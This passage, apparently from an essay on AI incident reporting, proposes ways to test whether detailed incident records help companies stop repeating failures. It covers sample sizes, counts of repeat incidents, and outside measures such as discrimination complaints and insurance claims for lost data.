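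If the new record raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 60%, a test with about 100 independent answers per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Well-known cases such as Replit's would be unsuitable for the test, because many engineers already know what happened. Language models would be poor substitutes for the engineers, since they may have seen accounts of the incidents in training.

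The most important test is whether failures stop repeating. Researchers could count an incident as a repeat if it involves the same weakness as one already in the database. They could give the detailed records to a random half of a group of companies first, then compare the number of repeats in each half. This would take a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction, researchers would need about 220 repeats among the companies without the records, assuming both halves use AI equally.

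Better records could also make repeats easier to recognize, so the count of repeats might rise even while failures became less common. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a measure from outside the database. Wei and Heim report a study by Kesari, which found that US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints about identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have improved their security because they feared the consequences of a report, so the result doesn't show that they learned from one another's mistakes.

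The same approach could work for AI. For hiring software, researchers could track discrimination complaints to employment regulators. For coding agents, they could use insurance claims for lost data.
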